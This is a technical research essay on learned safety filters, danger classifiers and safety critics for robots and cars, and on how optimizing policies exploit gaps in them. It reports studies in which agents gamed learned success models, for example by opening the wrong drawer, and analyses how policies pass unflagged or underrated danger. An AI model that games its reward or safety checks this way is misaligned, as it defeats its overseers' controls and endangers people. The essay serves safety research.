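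The physical test used an arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of four filters, the team replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the replayed movement jerked the tomato out suddenly, ACoFi and the original latent filter prevented almost none, while UNISafe and the team's filter still prevented many. With camera images two-thirds of a second old, the best competitor prevented half as many failures as the team's filter. Because the robot replayed fixed movements, this test could not show whether UNISafe would also stall on hardware.

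The filter sets its search distance from recent prediction errors. In the experiments, it aimed for the error to exceed this distance on 20% of steps. Each time the error did, the filter lowered a running parameter by 0.04, which widened the search. Otherwise, it raised the parameter by 0.01. A cap on the distance keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

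The resulting guarantee is modest. For a ten-second run with the settings of the physical test, it gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the search distance on at most 56% of steps. It covers only prediction errors, not failures, and assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. The search also raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, out of the 67 available at 15 decisions per second. Because the filter reacts to errors that have already occurred, it cannot detect a slippery road before the car is on it.

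## Which signal an optimizing policy can exploit more

The car encountered the world model's error by chance, since nobody had trained it to look for the slippery road. A policy in training encounters a signal's errors less randomly. Each update makes the behaviour that earned the most reward more frequent, so an error that lets the agent collect extra reward comes up more and more often, while an error on an unrewarding road stays rare.

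### Three kinds of gap

Dangerous behaviour can pass a learned signal in three ways:

- In a *missed failure*, the classifier scores a failure state as safe, as with the glass wall that it scores as open road.
- In an *unflagged approach*, the classifier recognises the failure but not the doomed states that lead to it. For a car at 20 m/s, a one-step label stays off from 40 m to 2 m before a concrete wall.
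- In an *underrated action*, the critic gives an action too low a risk although the failure labels are correct. It may score accelerating at 42 m as safe because no recorded car accelerated there.

A policy can find these gaps by trial and error, by planning with a model, or by following the critic's gradient. An algorithm that follows the gradient computes how a small change in the action would change the critic's output, then shifts the policy towards lower predicted risk. This can lead the policy to an action it has never tried.

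| Gap | Trial and error | Critic's gradient | Planning | Reward that makes it worth finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failure | Finds it once the agent has gone that way | Gives no warning | Finds it without a visit if the model predicts the reward | More than the safe alternative pays, after any loss from the failure |
| Unflagged approach | Finds it at once | Not available without a critic | Finds it if the plan ends before the failure | Any gain from speed or a late turn that exceeds the loss from the failure |
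| Underrated action | Finds it, and the failure then corrects the critic | Finds it without a trial | Finds it if the planner ranks actions by the critic | None, if the agent is minimizing predicted risk |

The exploitation in the last row can occur without any reward, because a recovery policy only tries to lower the critic's estimate, and a constrained agent over its limit does much the same. If the action also earns a high reward, the policy has a stronger incentive to choose it. Gao and colleagues attribute many violations during training to this combination.

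When an action's danger was underestimated, a recorded crash corrects the estimate. But if the classifier also supplies the label and labels a crash into a glass wall as safe, that crash doesn't correct the estimate.

### A route that pays 10 and a route that pays 8

Suppose the car can take two roads to a depot. The road with the glass wall gives a reward of 10, even after subtracting what the agent loses in the crash, and the safe road gives 8. The classifier is tested on 10,000 held-out states and gets only the 100 that show a car against a glass wall wrong, so its accuracy is 99%.

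An agent that maximizes reward while keeping its predicted failure rate at 0% takes the glass road in every episode, and its true failure rate is 100%. The classifier would block nothing on this road if used as a filter. An exact critic trained on the classifier's labels also scores the whole approach as safe. A critic trained on recorded collisions would score it as unsafe, and the agent would take the safe road, which yields 2 fewer units of reward.

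Penalizing real crashes more heavily does not help if the penalty is applied to the predicted cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows this with a choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe one, with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost model predicts 0 for both. The algorithm raises its penalty weight after each real violation, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action while the weight grows without limit.

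A partial miss is easier to repair. If the classifier outputs 0.2 at the glass wall and 0 on the safe road, any penalty weight λ above 10 makes the glass road worth less than 8. Rounding every output below 0.5 down to 0 prevents this repair. The repair also fails if the classifier falsely outputs 0.3 on the safe road. The glass road is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the safe road 8 − 0.3λ, so increasing λ makes the glass road more attractive. The repair therefore depends more on whether the classifier ranks the glass road as more dangerous than on the size of its errors.

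### The best argument on each side

The argument against critics is that they keep the classifier's weakness and add another. A critic that learns from a classifier misses the failures that the classifier misses, and so also underestimates the danger of the steps leading to them. The critic's own errors make it underestimate the danger of other actions, and the policy can follow the critic's gradient to find them. A classifier that takes only the current state as input provides no such gradient over actions, but a one-step guardrail that also takes the proposed action does.

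The argument against classifiers is that they don't flag the states leading up to a failure, even when avoiding it takes more than one step. Better labelling cannot fix this because the labels are already correct. A car that needs 40 m to stop and is 39 m from a wall can no longer stop in time, but it has not crashed yet. Labelling more states makes missed failures rarer, and more experience makes actions whose danger the critic underrates rarer, but neither shortens the stopping distance. The policy doesn't have to search for these unflagged states, because it passes through them on the way to every such failure.

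When a classifier supplies the labels in both designs, both miss the same failures. The choice is then between a classifier that doesn't flag the approach to danger and a critic that underrates the risk of some actions. Engineers can estimate the first problem from the system's stopping distance, but they have to measure the second because it depends on the critic's training and on how hard the policy searches.

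### Policies that learned to satisfy a success classifier

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from success classifiers. Scoring an unfinished task as finished is the same kind of optimistic mistake as missing a hazard. But a false success gives the agent reward directly, so the agent has reason to seek one out anywhere, whereas it has reason to exploit a missed hazard only where there is other reward to gain. Results on success classifiers therefore probably overstate how readily an agent would exploit a danger classifier.

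*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem while training a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. With a reward from a classifier trained once, the arm failed all ten trials of each task. With the full method, it succeeded in every trial. That method kept retraining the classifier, using the states that the policy visited as examples of failure, and a person answered 25 to 75 questions per task about whether an image showed success.

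Some of the zero scores are due to the difficulty of learning from rare success signals, not to exploitation. In the two harder simulated tasks, agents that received a correct but rare success signal also failed in most runs.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave a robot rising rewards during training on a nut-assembly task, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, when used as rewards, mostly failed in this way, predicting high success when true success was low. The paper's own specialised model more often gave failed attempts low scores, but its signal was sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models sometimes missed brief events, and a danger classifier with this flaw would miss a short collision.

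In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained some agents on a learned success model and, as a control that most such studies lack, trained others on the simulator's true signal. All the agents started from the same policy and used the same optimizer. The task was to have a simulated robot arm open the middle drawer of three when told to, with the upper one already partly open. The table shows the change in percentage points from starting rates of 17.2% for success and 14.1% for opening the wrong drawer and failing the task.

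| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned success model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had trouble telling wrong-drawer failures from successes, but the success rate and its overall accuracy both looked good. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved little in most failures, which made them easy to tell from successes. The wrong-drawer rate also rose on a physical arm, from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true signal.

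A standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy explains this. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each run by e^(r/β), where *r* is the run's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the car initially takes the glass road in 1% of runs, that share rises to 7% with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.5 and 97% with β = 0.25. A stronger penalty slows the growth but does not reverse it. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures kept growing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

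The formula also suggests a test that engineers can run before training. They score the initial policy's runs with the learned reward and check whether a given kind of failure scores higher, on average, than the runs it would replace. If it does, training should make that failure more common. The test was right in all nine of the team's comparisons, seven of which the team predicted in advance. In a block-stacking task, the test predicted that wrong-block stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

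For a danger signal, the score would be the reward minus the weighted predicted danger. The glass road scores 10 against an average of about 8, so the test would flag it. But this works only if somebody recognises the failures in the initial runs and the initial policy took the glass road at least once.

### Learned costs and critics

A safety critic can make large errors even before a policy optimizes against it. The critic in ReGuard, a guardrail by Pandya and colleagues, accepted 99% of safe steering actions but correctly rejected only 56% of unsafe ones, meaning those after which ReGuard's own fallback could not save the car. Pandya and colleagues attribute the misses to a value function that overestimates how well the fallback can recover.

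The worst-case backup makes this mistake easy because it assumes the best possible driving from the next step on. At 20 m/s and 41 m from the wall, the car can just stop in time with full braking at 5 m/s². If the fallback brakes at only 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 m and hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s. A critic that is exactly right about the best possible driving therefore rates this state safe, even though the fallback will crash from it.

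The rejection rate for unsafe actions means little without the acceptance rate for safe ones. GPT-5 rejected 92% of unsafe actions in the same test but accepted only 2% of safe actions. ReGuard's 56% rejection rate is not evidence of exploitation, because the team did not train a reward-seeking policy against it. A policy trained against ReGuard would start with the other 44% of unsafe actions open to it.

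Critics and cost models also tend to underestimate cost, as they would if the policy were exploiting them. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of agents mostly inside a world model that predicts cost. They compared predicted and real cost over 14 steps in 18 training runs, and the prediction was too low in 17. The shortfall was 33% in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight units and 35% for a simulated running robot.

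The team proved that this gap is the sum of two errors, averaged over the states that the real system visits. The first is the error in the predicted cost of the present step, and the second is the error in how the predicted next state changes the cost still to come. In the battle, the first error was less than 1% of the real cost. The model identified losses when they happened but predicted futures with too few of them, so labelling more losses would hardly have helped. The comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall the policy's search caused, because a world model can also be too optimistic by itself.

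Other results suggest that a critic can fail because the task takes the agent to unfamiliar states, even if the policy isn't searching for the critic's errors. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a cart-pole agent with one policy for reaching goals and another for safety. The goal policy took the agent to states that the safety policy had rarely visited in pre-training, where the safety critic had learned little.

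*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which introduced UNISafe, also tested the original latent safety filter with two task policies. The filter reduced failures from 41% to 30% with a policy trained on reward, but failures rose from 44% to 51% with a policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. With 100 runs per method, chance alone would often produce a seven-point difference, but the second result does not show that the filter helped.

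*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of critics. The researchers trained a task policy on reward alone while a filter network changed the policy's actions to satisfy a safety critic. This training should have exposed any large exploitable gaps in the critic, but the agent stayed safe in every test run of Car-Circle, a simulated driving task, and in 99.95% of 4,096 runs in which a simulated humanoid walked near protected areas.

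Two variations on the method show where gaps could open:

- The team replaced the filter network with a direct search that sampled 1,025 actions and chose the closest one to the proposal that the critic accepted. Safety in Car-Circle fell from 100% to 96.9%. In a simpler task with one position and one velocity, the search was as safe as the network.
- Without data from a backup policy that tries to stay safe, safety fell to 97.7% in Car-Circle and to 83.9% in the simpler task. The team suggests that the critic then had to judge actions unlike those in its data.

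Underrated actions would produce both effects, but the team trained only three agents per variation. The results also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 28 points in the simpler task without backup data. For its main comparisons in these two tasks, the team tested only the safest of three late versions of each agent, which would hide a policy that had begun to exploit the filter in one of the other two versions.

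### Frozen signals and signals that keep learning

If nobody updates the classifier in the two-route example, the share of runs on the glass road rises towards 100% and stays there. If a person labels the first crash, the classifier can learn to recognise the glass, and the gap then lasts only until the next update. But an agent that already takes the glass road in 97% of runs crashes about 97 times before that update if the person reviews its runs in batches of 100. Closing a gap this way always requires at least one failure, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when the first failure could kill somebody.

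The choice of states to label also matters. Singh and colleagues requested labels for the images with the highest predicted chance of success, since only those could be false successes. They found that requesting labels for the images the classifier was least sure of worked poorly. The equivalent for a danger signal would be to review the runs with the highest reward and the lowest predicted danger, and the glass road would be at the top of that list.

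A frozen signal is easier to test because it will not change after engineers have approved it. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it. The new policy was just as safe in Car-Circle and earned nearly as much reward, 18.5 against 19.2. However, the filter had learned from an agent with the same goal, so the new policy probably visited states like those the filter was trained on. The result is weaker evidence that the filter would work for a policy with a different task.

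Training against an adversary can help find gaps in the signal before it is frozen. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Turning Safety into Competence* for four-legged robots that play a touchdown game. They trained a safety critic against an opponent that tried to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. Then they froze the critic and trained the robot to win with the resulting filter in place. Any safety violation by a robot meant an immediate loss, and their robot won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods.

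Wu and colleagues also proved that no opponent that stays safe can outplay a robot trained to equilibrium behind such a filter. The proof covers only a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, so it assumes there are no actions whose danger the critic underrates. In practice, an adversary can expose such actions because each failure it forces corrects the critic, but it cannot expose a missed failure because the signal it trains on does not count the event as a failure.

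### A training cost and a runtime filter

A policy is least able to exploit a filter that it never trained with. It may still encounter the filter's errors by chance, and testing the filter on that policy's own runs gives a fair estimate of how often this happens. If the policy trains through the filter on reward alone, as in *FAITH*, it can learn by trial and error which dangerous actions get through. If it trains on the critic's gradient, it can move towards actions whose danger the critic underestimates, even if it has never taken them. In either case, a test on the initial policy's runs no longer gives a reliable estimate of the filter's error rate.

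Training through a filter can also make an agent safer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter and added it afterwards, safety fell from 100% to 98.4% in Car-Circle and to 97.5% in the simpler task. Average return in Car-Circle fell by more than half. They suggest that a policy not adapted to the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which makes a good filter harder to learn. In these tasks, the benefit of adapting to the filter outweighed any harm from exploiting it.

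An immediate-danger classifier leaves a policy free to approach danger mainly when it is used only as a filter. When it is used as a training penalty, a cost critic carries the penalty back to earlier decisions. Using the same signal for training and filtering, as SQRL did, adds little protection against failures the signal misses, because the filter approves the same unsafe behaviour that training favoured. A filter protects better if its errors differ from those of the training signal, as they might for the filter in *When World Models Lie*, which reacts to observed prediction errors.

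### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains otherwise identical agents against the competing signals and measures how far each signal's predictions drift from the truth. A suitable experiment would test two sources of labels at each of three horizons. The table shows which gaps each combination leaves.

| Labels | One-step classifier | k-step classifier | Bootstrapped critic |
|---|---|---|---|
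| True labels from the simulator | Unflagged approaches | Approaches longer than *k* steps | Underrated actions |
| Labels from a learned classifier | Unflagged approaches, missed failures | Approaches longer than *k* steps, missed failures | Underrated actions, missed failures |

The task could be the two-route example with steering added and some walls made of concrete. All six agents would start from the same policy and have the same reward, optimizer and amount of training, and one classifier would supply all the learned labels. The signals would stay frozen at first, as in *CriticHack*. A seventh agent, trained directly on the true failure cost, would show what is achievable on the task.

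At regular intervals, the researchers would pause training, run each policy several hundred times and compare the share of runs that failed with the share that the signal flagged. They should count a flag only if the car could still have avoided the crash. Otherwise, the one-step classifier with true labels would get a perfect score, since it flags every crash just before it happens. Each signal's threshold should produce the same false-alarm rate on the initial policy, so that no signal can win by flagging everything.

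The initial difference between true and predicted failure would show how good each signal is before optimization, and the growth of that difference would measure exploitation. The unflagged approach should produce a large initial difference that changes little. Missed failures should produce a small one that grows as the policy finds the glass road. Theory gives less guidance on underrated actions, so the bootstrapped critic with true labels would be the most informative of the six. If its difference stayed small while the policy improved, the main objection to critics would be much weaker.

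The critic looks further ahead than the *k*-step classifier and also learns from its own predictions, so comparing the two signals doesn't show which difference is responsible for the result. A critic trained on complete runs, without bootstrapping, would separate the two effects. Plotting the results against each policy's distance from its starting point would also help show whether a strict signal looks hard to exploit only because it stopped the policy from changing.

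The experiment is feasible in simulation. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% takes about 700 test runs per policy, or 42,000 for six policies at ten checkpoints each. Repeating the training five times, to account for variation between training runs, brings the total to 210,000. Later versions could update the signals on new failures, or use the signals as filters instead of training costs.
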